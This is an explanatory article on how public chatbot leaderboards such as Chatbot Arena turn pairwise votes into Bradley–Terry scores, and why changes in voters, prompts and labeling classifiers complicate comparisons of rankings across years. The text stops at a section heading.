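# Changing voters on public chatbot leaderboards: comparing rankings across years

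## What an arena vote records and how votes become a score

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a prompt to two unnamed large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Visitors read the two answers side by side and vote on them, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. It opened in April 2023, later became LMArena, and was renamed Arena in January 2026. Its text ranking of 22 November 2026 covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

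Sites that work this way are called arenas, and one comparison, from prompt to vote, is called a battle. Chatbot Arena, the largest, has run long enough that its votes are also a record of how people judge AI answers over time. Whether a score from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 depends first on what a single vote contains.

### A battle from prompt to vote

Suppose a visitor pastes in a stiff cover letter and asks for a warmer version. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote at once or send a follow-up, which goes to the same two models. The standard battle has four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the site then draws new models for the next prompt.

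Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations from influencing votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count toward the ranking. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but those votes don't count.

Voters write their own prompts. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the site's founding paper, that they set no questions because they wanted a variety of real uses. In their January 2024 data, the average prompt was about 95 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the average answer was 269. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most people evidently voted after a single exchange.

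The public log records fairly little of this. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the log of 1.8 million battles between April 2023 and August 2024. For each battle, the log lists the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt, the number of turns and the lengths of the texts. It also flags code, mathematics and refusals, and includes seven difficulty tags that an AI model assigned afterwards. It identifies the voter by a judge identifier, a scrambled code derived from a network address. The log contains neither the prompt nor the answers, and nobody asked the voter for a reason. A researcher can see that someone writing in Portuguese preferred B on a given afternoon, but not whether B's letter was warmer or A's included a made-up previous employer.

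### From research project to company

The research group LMSYS launched the site on 24 April 2023 and announced it on 3 May in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The first ranking covered about a week and some 4,700 votes, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena*, a later copy of that post. An open model named Vicuna ranked first, and in November 2026 Vicuna 13B was still on the list, in 393rd place.

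The site had collected more than 130,000 votes by December 2023 and about 240,000, from some 90,000 users, by January 2024. The log that Chen and colleagues used contains 1.8 million votes up to mid-August 2024, and Arena (2026) counted 9,191,536 on 18 November 2026. The daily rate has also risen, from the one to two thousand votes that Chiang and colleagues reported for early 2024 to about 12,600 between 18 and 22 November 2026.

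One smooth curve through these figures would be misleading because the counting method changed. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site's running list of changes, notes that in August 2025 the totals began to include battles involving models that no longer appear on the leaderboard. This change raised the count without any additional voting.

The project became a company in April 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports annualized revenue of $100 million by that June, from a paid service that gives AI labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Arena therefore sells evaluations to AI labs while also ranking labs' models.

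### How votes become a score

The 427 models on the November list make 90,951 possible pairs, and a model that left the site in 2023 has never met one that arrived in 2026. A plain table of win rates would be full of holes. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, fills them with a strong assumption: each competitor has a single number, its strength, and the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two strengths. On the scale that Arena uses, the formula is

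P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is A's score minus B's. With no gap the chance is 50%. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, and a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one, or 91%. The 400 and the 10 come from chess ratings and are only a convention. Chiang and colleagues write the same model with the constant e in place of 10, and one unit on their scale equals about 174 Arena points.

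Scores are calculated from votes by applying the formula in reverse. Suppose two models have met 100 times, with 50 wins for A, 30 for B and 20 ties. LMSYS's December 2023 update on the site's methods, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. That gives A 60 wins and B 40, and the score gap that fits this result is 400 × log10(60/40), or about 70 points. With hundreds of models, no single pair determines the scores, so the software finds the set of scores that makes all the recorded votes together most probable. The gap between two models that have never met is worked out through common opponents. If X is 150 points above Z, and Y is 80 above Z, then X is 70 above Y.

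Before that update the site used Elo, the chess method, which adjusts a rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. This suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. LMSYS reasoned that it could drop the step-by-step updating because most models on the site were static and it had the full history of games. Under Bradley–Terry the order of the votes doesn't matter. This makes the ranking steadier but complicates the study of change over time, because a score on today's leaderboard pools votes from every period in which the site offered the model. If the site retired a model in 2023, its score still depends on votes from that year.

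The formula's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 1,000 points to every score leaves them unchanged. To fix the scale, a leaderboard picks an anchor model and holds its score at a set value. On Arena's text leaderboard, the anchor has been Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from the French company Mistral, at 1114. Scores from calculations with different zeros can't be compared directly. For example, LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which presents the site's open-source ranking code, includes sample output with a different zero. It puts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1124, only ten points above Mixtral's anchor value, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was far stronger than Mixtral. On the November 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks 95th and Mixtral 360th.

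### Reading the ranking of November 2026

For the week of 16–22 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists these text scores among others:

| Place | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (High) | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
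| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

Arena's leaderboard of 22 November has the same two scores at the top, 7 points apart. Ten to the power of −7/400 is 0.961, and 1/1.961 is 0.51, so the formula gives the leader about 51 wins in 100 battles against the second-placed model, with any ties split evenly. Gemini 4 Hydrogen (High), in joint eighteenth place with 1490, was 37 points behind the leader and would still be expected to win about 45 battles in 100 against it. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with a score of 1305, would be expected to win more than one in five.

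If the errors in the top two scores are independent, the gap between them is 7 points, plus or minus about 11, which corresponds to a share of between 49% and 53% for the leader. Arena therefore prints a rank spread beside each rank, showing the best and worst places the model could hold given every model's margin of error. On the rounded figures above, Gemini 4 Carbon could be anywhere from first to third.

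Arena now extends the basic model with style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Where this adjustment applies, the percentages describe answers that are alike in length and formatting.

### Better than the other one, or good enough

Two of the four buttons record a decisive vote, a choice of A or B. The voter compares the two cover letters on the screen and needs no opinion on how good a cover letter ought to be. Chiang and colleagues asked people to compare answers instead of grading them because they thought it would be hard to get a large and changing crowd to apply one grading scale.

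A voter who chooses "both are bad" is judging the answers against a standard that is not on the screen. In a simple model by Chen and colleagues, each answer has a quality as the voter perceives it, and the voter has a threshold for the lowest quality they would accept. If even the better answer falls below the threshold, the voter rejects both. Suppose two voters both rate the two letters 6 and 4 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the first letter, while a voter with a threshold of 7 presses "both are bad", although they agree about which letter is better.

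The "both are bad" share, the fraction of votes that reject both answers, is therefore almost the only place where the standard voter judges quality in absolute terms. The ranking reflects almost nothing of this judgment, because its scores measure only the gaps between models. If the calculation treats such a vote as a tie, it pulls the two scores slightly together, just as it would if both answers had been superb. A whole generation of models could fall short of what people want without the leaderboard showing it. People can also become harder to please while the order of the models stays the same. Chen and colleagues found that voters did reject both answers more often over time, even when the two models had not changed.

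### What can change while a model stays the same

LMSYS ran into this problem within the site's first year. In the December 2023 ranking, the March version of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1201 and the June version 1152. A 49-point gap means the older version should beat the newer one about 57% of the time. But the site had replaced the March version with the June version on 27 June, so their votes came from different periods and mostly different conditions. LMSYS listed three possible explanations: the users and their prompts or voting habits had changed, the older version had never been compared with the models that arrived after July, or people really did prefer it. LMSYS then put the March version back online and compared the two directly. After 1,000 new votes, the older version was still doing well. In November 2026 it still ranks higher, at 307th against 318th.

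The episode is reassuring about GPT-4 but less so about comparisons in general, because LMSYS had to collect new votes to settle the matter, and someone working from old records usually can't. A company can change a model without renaming the product or telling anyone, so the first precaution is to use frozen models, whose versions don't change. A frozen model can be a dated snapshot or a fixed set of open weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, published for anyone to download). Five other sources of change remain even when the model is frozen.

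The mix of people voting may change from year to year, which is called composition change. If most voters were hobbyists in one year and office workers in another, the results could shift even if no individual had changed their mind.

The same person may also judge differently from one year to the next. Someone who has spent a year with better assistants may reject a letter they would once have accepted, or notice mistakes they used to miss. This change, called judge drift, looks exactly like composition change in a yearly total, and only data that follow the same voters over time can separate the two.

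Scores also depend on the prompt mix, which is the proportion of prompts in each language, subject and difficulty level. Models are rarely equally strong in every subject, so a model that writes good poems and poor code will lose ground when more programmers join, whatever their standards. The prompt mix tends to change when the voters do, since new people bring new questions, but it can also change when regular visitors learn what AI can do and start asking for more.

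A model's opponents change all the time, and this can affect its score because models have particular strengths and weaknesses. It would not affect the score if the Bradley–Terry assumption held perfectly, because one number would then describe a model against every rival. The site also does not choose pairs evenly. LMArena (2025) described showing the newest and the best models more often, partly because visitors wanted to try them. Changes in the set of models affect ranks even more than scores. In the August edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 (Max) stood 13th with 1485 points. In late November it had 1488 points but stood 22nd, because stronger models had come in above it.

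Finally, the rules determine which votes count, how much weight each carries and which buttons the voter sees. Since March 2026 the site has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since 12 May it has counted the resulting votes. Arena notes that every counted vote from these battles is a choice of A or B, because the site discards the battles that users skip. Including these votes in the total therefore lowers the "both are bad" share, even if voters are no easier to please.

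### Why compare across years at all

Despite these problems, one good reason to compare rankings from different dates is to measure progress. Vicuna's fall from first place to 393rd shows that models improved, but not by how much. Measuring that requires putting the old and new scores on one scale.

Another reason is an interest in the voters themselves. People often complain that a chatbot has become worse, but in ordinary use it is nearly impossible to tell whether the chatbot has declined or their expectations have risen. Chen and colleagues point out that a proper test would need people to judge the same unchanged system repeatedly over a long period without knowing which system it was. Arena's archive comes close to that, but nobody designed it as a study of human judgment, so much of the work is reconstructing who was voting and under what conditions.

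The third use matters most in practice. Developers train models on human preferences, and old votes are a large, cheap supply of them. LMArena said in April 2025 that it shared 20% of its data with the companies that supply models. In February 2026 Arena released Max, a system built on more than five million of the site's votes, which sends each prompt to the model most likely to handle it well. For purposes like these, votes from 2023 and 2026 are usually pooled. If the voters of 2023 accepted answers that later voters would have rejected, the labels encode different standards, as Chen and colleagues warn. A developer who trains on "both are bad" votes from both years would then be teaching the model two standards for an acceptable answer, probably without knowing it.

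## Finding out who votes and how that has changed

A ranking can change because different people are voting. This is hard to check on Arena because the published votes include very little information about the voters.

### What the records contain about a voter

In July 2023 LMSYS released 33,000 conversations with votes from April to June of that year. According to Arena's copy of the announcement, each record contains the two models, the full text, the vote, an anonymized user ID, the detected language, the time, and tags for offensive content. The much larger log of August 2024 leaves out the text but keeps the time, the language and a judge identifier. Neither release gives a voter's age, occupation or country. Language is a poor substitute for country, since a prompt in Spanish could come from Spain, Mexico or the United States.

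The judge identifier also has problems because it comes from a network address and so, as Chen and colleagues point out, follows a device or network rather than a person. Someone who votes on both a phone and a laptop can appear as two voters, and a student residence that shares one address can appear as one very active voter. Home connections also get new addresses from time to time, which makes a returning voter look new. The number of identifiers can therefore be higher or lower than the number of people, and the log alone doesn't contain enough information to correct the count.

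Even so, the counts clearly show that the number of voters grew enormously. The first figure below comes from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), the second from the founding paper by LMSYS, and the third from the log that Chen and colleagues studied. All three are counts of network addresses, whatever term the source uses.

| Up to | Votes | Voters | Votes per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
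| July 2023 | about 53,000 | about 19,000 addresses | 2.8 |
| January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 users | 2.7 |
| August 2024 | 1,795,852 | 491,867 judge identifiers | 3.7 |

The number of voters rose about 26-fold in thirteen months. At least four in five identifiers in the August log had no votes by January. A ranking from 2023 therefore reflects a small early crowd, and later voters dominate any pool that combines votes from 2023 and 2024. Votes from 2024 make up 92% of those on frozen pairs (two unchanging models compared repeatedly).

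Many more people used the site than voted on it. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations from 210,000 addresses, about eleven times the number that had voted by July of that year. The conversations came from the arena and a separate demonstration page for Vicuna. By March 2024 the arena had drawn more than a million visitors, but LMSYS noted that not every visit led to a vote because the site also offers ordinary chat with one model. Voters are the visitors who choose to take an extra step, so making that step easier can change the mix of voters even if the mix of visitors stays the same. Something like this may have happened in 2026, when Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles.

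### A few voters cast many of the votes

Voters cast three or four votes each on average, but the number varies widely. Chen and colleagues found that 22% of the votes on frozen pairs came from the busiest 1% of identifiers. These four or five thousand identifiers account for about 275,000 votes, or roughly 55 to 70 each. Some may be networks shared by many people.

A second group, the 24,508 identifiers that Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, matters more for comparisons over time. They make up 6% of the identifiers with votes on frozen pairs and account for 29% of the votes, about 15 each. The other 94% averaged 2.4 votes each before the voter left or came back under a new address. Because these brief visitors cast 71% of the votes, two rankings made a year apart will have few voters in common, even if the number of votes is the same.

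Anyone using the log can test how much a result depends on the heavy voters by leaving them out or by giving each identifier the same total weight. Chen and colleagues left them out, and their main result barely changed. The brief visitors are harder to deal with because no one can follow them over time, so a study of the same voters at two dates has to rely on the small group that returned. People who keep coming back to an AI comparison site for months are probably more interested in AI than those who try it once, so findings about them may not apply to other voters.

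### Events that brought in different voters

The voting population did not change at a steady pace. LMSYS noticed early on that daily votes spiked whenever it added new models or updated the ranking. People who come because of a launch may want different things from those who come at other times, so it helps to know when the largest spikes occurred.

The August 2024 log ends during a period of higher traffic. On 7 August, just after OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest appeared on the site, traffic rose from about 5,808 battles a day to 7,511. Chen and colleagues estimate that the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 8.7 percentage points at that date. They measured this increase on frozen pairs, so none of those battles included the new model.

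Newcomers don't easily explain the 8.7-point rise in the share of votes rejecting both answers. The extra battles made up about 23% of the new daily total. If existing voters had carried on as before, newcomers would have had to reject both answers about 38 points more often than everyone else to raise the overall share that much, which would be a very large difference. More of the voters may have been new than the traffic figures suggest, since most voters leave after a few votes and the other 77% of battles could have come from different people than the week before. The prompts may also have changed. The log ends on 14 August, so it can't be used to tell whether the jump lasted. The safest course is to run any analysis both with and without that final week.

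A much larger wave came a year later, in August 2025, when an image model nicknamed nano-banana appeared on the site and the pictures people made and edited with it went viral. Many visitors guessed correctly that the model came from Google. Traffic rose tenfold that month, and soon afterwards Wei-Lin Chiang, the company's chief technology officer, reported more than three million monthly users. The whole log up to August 2024 contains fewer than half a million voters.

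Some of these visitors asked for pictures in parts of the site that could only produce text. They might ask for a cat in a spacesuit, get two written answers and vote on them. On 2 September 2025 Arena began using a language model to find such requests and exclude them from its vision ranking, which covers models that answer questions about images. Six days later it extended the filter to the text ranking. The filter removes only the misdirected requests, so if someone who came for the pictures then asked for a soup recipe, their vote on the recipe still counts in the text ranking. A text score from September 2025 may therefore reflect a somewhat different group of voters from one in July, even after filtering.

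The change in voters was clearer for the video rankings. When they started in August 2025, people made and judged videos on Arena's server on Discord, a group-chat service. Other members could see a person's prompt and the two resulting videos, and could also vote. Arena revealed the models' names after the second vote and counted only the votes cast before then. Its main video ranking included votes from onlookers, while a separate category used only votes from the prompt's author.

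In January 2026 Arena started to combine these votes with votes from its website. In March it announced that only a prompt's author could vote after the move to the site, and it dropped the separate author category. An author knows what the video was supposed to look like, while an onlooker has only the written prompt and may prefer the more spectacular clip. The old author category is therefore a better starting point than the old main ranking for comparing video models between 2025 and late 2026, although it doesn't remove the difference between Discord users and website users.

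### How a new mix of voters moves a score

Suppose the site has two groups of voters. Group A prefers model X to model Y 60% of the time, and group B does so 40% of the time. If group A casts a share w of the votes, X's share of the wins is

0.6w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.2w

When A casts 80% of the votes, X wins 56% of the battles, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log10(56/44), or about 42 Arena points. If A's share of the votes then falls to half, X wins exactly 50% of the battles and the lead disappears, even though no voter has changed their mind and neither model has changed.

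The shift equals the change in A's share multiplied by the difference between the groups, here 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Near an even split, one percentage point of the votes corresponds to about 7 Arena points. A large change in who votes has little effect on the gap between two models when the groups agree about them. If the groups had differed by only 5 points instead of 20, the same change in voters would have moved the gap by about 10 Arena points.

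Real changes will often combine a shift in who votes with a shift in what voters prefer. Suppose that group A's share of the voters falls to half, and that its members also vote for X less often, 56% of the time instead of 60%. X now wins 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 48% of the battles, 8 points fewer than at the start. The new mix of voters accounts for 6 of those points. The other 2 come from the 4-point drop within group A, which is half of the voters. Separating the two effects requires a result for each group, and so a way to tell the groups apart.

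The overall votes alone can't reveal the groups. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an invented example of six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. The other population has ten equal groups with varied tastes, and each group's favorite is a, b or c. For every pair of models, both populations split their votes 60 to 40 in the same direction, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks them from a to f in both cases. The top three include everyone's favorite in the second population, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of people like least.

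The electorate could therefore change from one of these populations to the other without changing any scores, so a steady ranking is weak evidence that the electorate has stayed the same. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a different ranking method that reserves room near the top for the favorites of large minorities. Their method needs several comparisons from each person, and more for a longer top list. A typical Arena voter makes too few comparisons for a list of any length.

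### How much voters actually differ

Given the algebra, the central question is how much groups differ. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) looked for differences between individuals. They used the votes that LMSYS released in 2023, in which 115 of 13,383 users had voted in at least 25 battles. They calculated a personal ranking of the models for each of these 115 users and compared it with the overall ranking using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

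With Bradley–Terry scores, the correlation averaged 0.043 and was below 0.1 for 66 of the 115 users. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many people's preferences have little to do with the global consensus. If that were right, changes in who votes would be a very serious problem, because they could reorder the whole list.

The small number of votes per person is a reason for doubt. These users wrote 59 different prompts on average. With 20 models in the data and two in each battle, that is about six battles per model for each user. Six is too few to judge a model reliably, because a model with an even chance of winning each battle would still win two or fewer about one time in three.

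For a rough estimate of how much this matters, suppose that all 115 users had identical tastes and that the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 120 points. With six battles per model, each personal score would have a random error of at least 140 points, which is more than the real differences between the models. The correlation between one user's scores and the true ones would then be about 0.65 for a user with the average number of votes, and about 0.5 for one with the minimum of 25.

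Sparse votes can therefore explain much of why the average correlation is below 1, but they shouldn't on their own bring it down to 0.043. The rest seems to have more to do with the calculation than with the users. When Gârbacea and colleagues applied the Elo method to the same votes, the average correlation was 0.432, ten times as high. Differences in taste can't explain the gap between the two results, because both come from the same people's votes.

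Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is better at picking up individual preferences. It seems at least as likely that the method becomes unreliable with so few votes. If a model has won both of its battles judged by a user, a higher score always fits slightly better, so no finite score is best and the model's final place depends on software settings. Elo is less affected by this because it starts every model at the same rating and, with the setting used in the study, moves it by at most 32 points per battle.

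The figure of 0.432 is below the rough benchmark of 0.65, which leaves room for real disagreement, but Elo's less efficient use of the votes could also have lowered it. One test would be to shuffle the user IDs, so that each artificial "user" has votes from many people, and repeat the analysis. If the artificial users also averaged about 0.43, the original result would be no evidence of personal taste. Some of the real differences may also come from what people ask about. One user in the study kept to four clusters of topics while another ranged widely, and a person who asks only about code will end up with a ranking of models for code.

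Groups are easier to study than individuals because their members' votes can be pooled. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project by the research-recruitment company Prolific, which paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. The participants came from 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. They chose their own topics, talked to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and then judged which was better overall and on four specific qualities. Each group supplied at least 1,848 comparisons, or about 130 per model, compared with six per model in the individual rankings.

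Age made the most difference to the rankings. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places away from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher among older people than younger ones, and came first among older people in both countries. Older participants also declared more ties, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

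These differences are far smaller than a correlation of 0.043 would imply. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so some of the movement in rank reflects tiny differences in score. If Arena's voters became much older, the rankings would probably change somewhat, with the occasional model moving a long way. But HUMAINE's participants mostly asked for information, and groups that agree on such questions might disagree more about fiction or code.

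### Reweighting votes to a fixed population

If the groups are known, a researcher can correct for a changing mix by reweighting the votes so that every period represents the same population. In the invented example, the standard could be the first year's mix of 80% A and 20% B. In the second year each group casts half of the votes, so each vote from A gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each vote from B a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. X's share is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. This restores the 42-point lead, which is correct because nobody changed their mind.

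The correction reduces precision somewhat, since 100 votes with these weights carry about as much information as 74 equally weighted ones. It can't help if a group was absent in one of the years. It also assumes that the members of a group who voted in one year resemble those who voted in another. This is doubtful for a new technology, because a 60-year-old who sought out a chatbot arena in 2023 was probably more of an enthusiast than one who did so in 2026.

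Since July 2025, Arena has given battles less weight the more often the same kind of battle occurs, which balances the models but does not adjust for who votes. Researchers can use the public log to hold constant the mix of prompt languages or the balance between first-time and returning identifiers. Both adjustments are worth making, but neither would detect a shift from English-speaking students to English-speaking accountants.

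### Arenas that know more about their voters

An arena's operator may choose not to collect information about voters. The French government opened an arena, compar:IA, in October 2024, mainly to gather preferences in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 300,000 visitors and 250,000 votes by February 2026, with 89% of the prompts in French. Visitors need no account, and the site keeps only short-term session codes. It does not record age, profession, education or location. Termignon and colleagues say that the votes therefore cannot be weighted to correct for an unbalanced set of voters.

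The public data from compar:IA have kept growing. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses a July 2026 release with about 208,000 human reactions to answers from at least 119 models. The release records the mode in which people voted. Users picked the two models themselves in 19% of the decisive votes, while 72% came from random pairs. Researchers can therefore separate these two groups of votes even if they know nothing else about the voters.

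By early 2026, a large change in those voters was already expected. Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, and PIX, a French platform for testing digital skills, had built it into its course on AI. Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use the arena through PIX during 2026, five times the number of visitors it had received since it opened. If even a small fraction of them vote, students will make up a much larger share of the voters behind a French ranking from late 2026 than behind one from 2025. The site does not record which voters are students.

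SEAL Showdown, which the data-labeling company Scale AI launched in September 2025, takes the opposite approach. Its voters are contributors on Outlier, a platform that Scale runs. Scale says it can verify each user's country, education, profession, language and age, and that the voters come from more than 100 countries and 200 professional fields. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, the site occasionally interrupts an ordinary chat to ask the user to compare the current model's answer with one from a randomly chosen opponent. Scale does not pay for these votes, but a product manager quoted in Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) describes free access to expensive models as the perk.

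By January 2026 Showdown had enough data for a study of occupations. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 battles. It found that people's professions affected which models they preferred, and that the topics they asked about did not fully explain this effect. This suggests that a shift from programmers to lawyers could change a ranking even if a researcher adjusted for subject matter. Scale calls its rankings representative, but people who have signed up to work on AI data differ from the general public, however many countries they live in. Researchers can use the recorded facts to reweight these voters by age or profession, but reweighting doesn't make Outlier contributors typical of their professions.

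HUMAINE goes furthest, because it recruits people by group and then weights the results to census figures. Its statistical model gives each AI model a baseline strength, plus an adjustment for every age group, ethnic group and political group. A model's strength in the population as a whole is

baseline + (1/√3) × (average age adjustment + average ethnicity adjustment + average politics adjustment)

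where each average uses the groups' shares of the population as weights. The factor 1/√3 keeps three sets of adjustments from having more influence than one set would. The method also pulls the estimated adjustments towards zero unless the votes clearly support them, which reduces the noise that troubles individual rankings. It assumes that the adjustments simply add up, so that age has the same effect among Democrats as among Republicans. From the population strengths, Petrova and colleagues work out the score that they publish: the points a model could expect from meeting each of the other 27 models once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

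Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance the panel by gender, education or social class. The main study also covers only two countries, although Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* mentions further participants from Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and North Africa. People who take paid online studies may also differ from others of the same age and politics in ways that weighting by census data cannot correct.

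Showdown began in September 2025, and HUMAINE's leading models date from the same year, so neither can supply the missing facts about Arena's voters in 2023 and 2024, though both provide estimates of how much groups differ. If someone suspects that Arena's voters grew older between two dates, they can multiply HUMAINE's difference between age groups on a pair of models by the largest plausible shift in ages. The result is a rough ceiling on how far this change could have moved the gap between those two models.

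## Finding out what voters ask and how that has changed

Visitors write their own prompts, so comparing rankings from two years also means comparing two sets of prompts. Arena labels prompts by language, subject and difficulty. Language is fairly easy to track, but the other labels need more care because Arena has changed the software that assigns them, which can look like a change in what people ask.

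### Languages and subjects since 2023

English makes up a much smaller share of prompts than it once did. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined prompts' language tags from April 2023 to January 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site. Their chart shows English falling from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50%, but their text says other languages rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, which would put English at about 76% and then 56.5%. Either way, English fell by around 20 points or more. The decline seems to have slowed since then, as LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* still puts English at slightly more than half in the summer of 2025.

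Russian grew from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but was back at 6.2% by January 2025. Comparing only two dates could miss the rise or the later fall, so monthly shares are safer to use.

*Chatbot Arena Categories*, an October 2024 post by Li, Chiang and colleagues, reported that hard prompts, coding, mathematics and instruction following had all gained share since the launch. Instruction following covers prompts with precise requirements, such as three paragraphs with exactly five adjectives in each. Singh and colleagues report that multi-turn conversations gained share too, but they cite the same post, and its text doesn't mention that trend.

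Coding made up 280,000 of the first 1.5 million votes, or 19%, according to a mid-2024 presentation by LMSYS. In the summer of 2025 its share was 25.8%. The two figures differ in what they count, since the first covers all votes since the launch and the second covers only the first vote in each session over two months. Over roughly the same period, the share of prompts longer than 500 tokens rose from about 10% to 13.5%. That increase is useful evidence because prompt length can be measured without judging difficulty.

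Li and colleagues also saw more hard prompts during the school year, so a difference between July and October may reflect little more than the school holidays.

The latest known shift came in May 2026, when Arena began counting votes from one-model chats that it had turned into battles. Arena describes the prompts in these chats as longer and harder, with more coding and instruction following, but gives no percentages. It also planned to gradually add the votes collected this way since March, so the mix of prompts behind a spring 2026 score may depend on when someone downloaded the score.

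### How prompts get their labels

Arena's coding label comes from simple rules that detect code blocks, commands and the names of programming languages. The rules check for code blocks in the answers as well as the prompt, so the coding share can rise because models answer differently. For example, if someone asks how to find the largest file on a laptop, a model from 2023 might have described which menus to click, while a later one gives a one-line command in a code block. The same question could then count as coding only with the later model. In October 2025 Arena also narrowed the rules to exclude text that merely resembled code and applied the new version to old votes, so the 25.8% from that summer is not comparable with a share calculated today.

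A language model assigns most other subject labels using a checklist. For creative writing, the checklist includes originality and emotional expression, so a sarcastic thank-you email qualifies but an ordinary one doesn't. Labeling millions of prompts requires a cheap model, so Arena's researchers first test candidates on a few thousand battles that stronger models have already labeled.

Precision is the fraction of the prompts labeled as belonging to a category that really belong there, and recall is the fraction of the prompts in the category that the classifier finds. Arena's old classifier, Llama 3 70B, had a precision of 0.566 and a recall of 0.886 on instruction following, so it found most of the right prompts but also labeled many wrong ones. Its replacement in 2025, DeepSeek V3, was much stricter, with a precision of 0.886 and a recall of 0.698. LMArena says this change largely explains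 why the share of instruction-following prompts appeared to fall that year.

The same figures give a rough size for the effect. The correctly labeled prompts are equal to the true share times recall, and also to the labeled share times precision. It follows that

labeled share = true share × recall / precision

For instruction following, dividing a classifier's recall by its precision gives the ratio of the share of prompts it labels to the true share. That ratio is 1.57 for the old classifier and 0.79 for the new one, so the switch alone would halve the reported share. LMArena's figure of 21.0% for the summer of 2025 implies a true share of about 27%, and the old classifier would have labeled about 42% of the same prompts as instruction following.

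| Category | Share in summer 2025 | Estimated effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 37.3% | up by a fifth |
| Instruction following | 21.0% | down by half |
| Creative writing | 11.7% | none |
| Mathematics | 6.9% | down 4% |

The row for hard prompts is the most difficult to interpret. LMArena reports a substantial increase in them, but switching to the new classifier would raise their share from 31% to 37% even if people asked the same questions. Some of the increase, perhaps much of it, may be an artifact of the switch. Creative writing's share fell, and the switch doesn't explain the drop, so a real change in what people asked seems more likely.

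These are estimates. The size of the effect depends on the mix of prompts in the test sample, and large language models, not people, assigned the "true" labels. A prompt counted as hard if at least two of four models agreed that it was.

### Checking for a change of classifier

When a category's share of prompts changes suddenly, a researcher can take random samples of prompts from before and after the change, shuffle them together without their dates, and have one fixed version of a model label them all with the same instructions. If the published share halved but the new labels show no change, the classifier is the likely cause.

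Tracking what voters ask requires the text of their prompts, which LMArena has released for 33,000 conversations from 2023 and 140,000 from April to July 2025. With 2,000 prompts from each period and a category share near 20%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that an apparent drop from 42% to 21% is false, but not to study a change of a point or two.

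Running the old classifier on the recent prompts also helps, and is possible here because Llama 3's weights are public. The ratio of the two classifiers' shares then gives a conversion factor between the old series and the new. Neither check detects whether a classifier makes different mistakes on old and new prompts, so someone has to label a few hundred prompts from each period by hand.

### How many prompts are new

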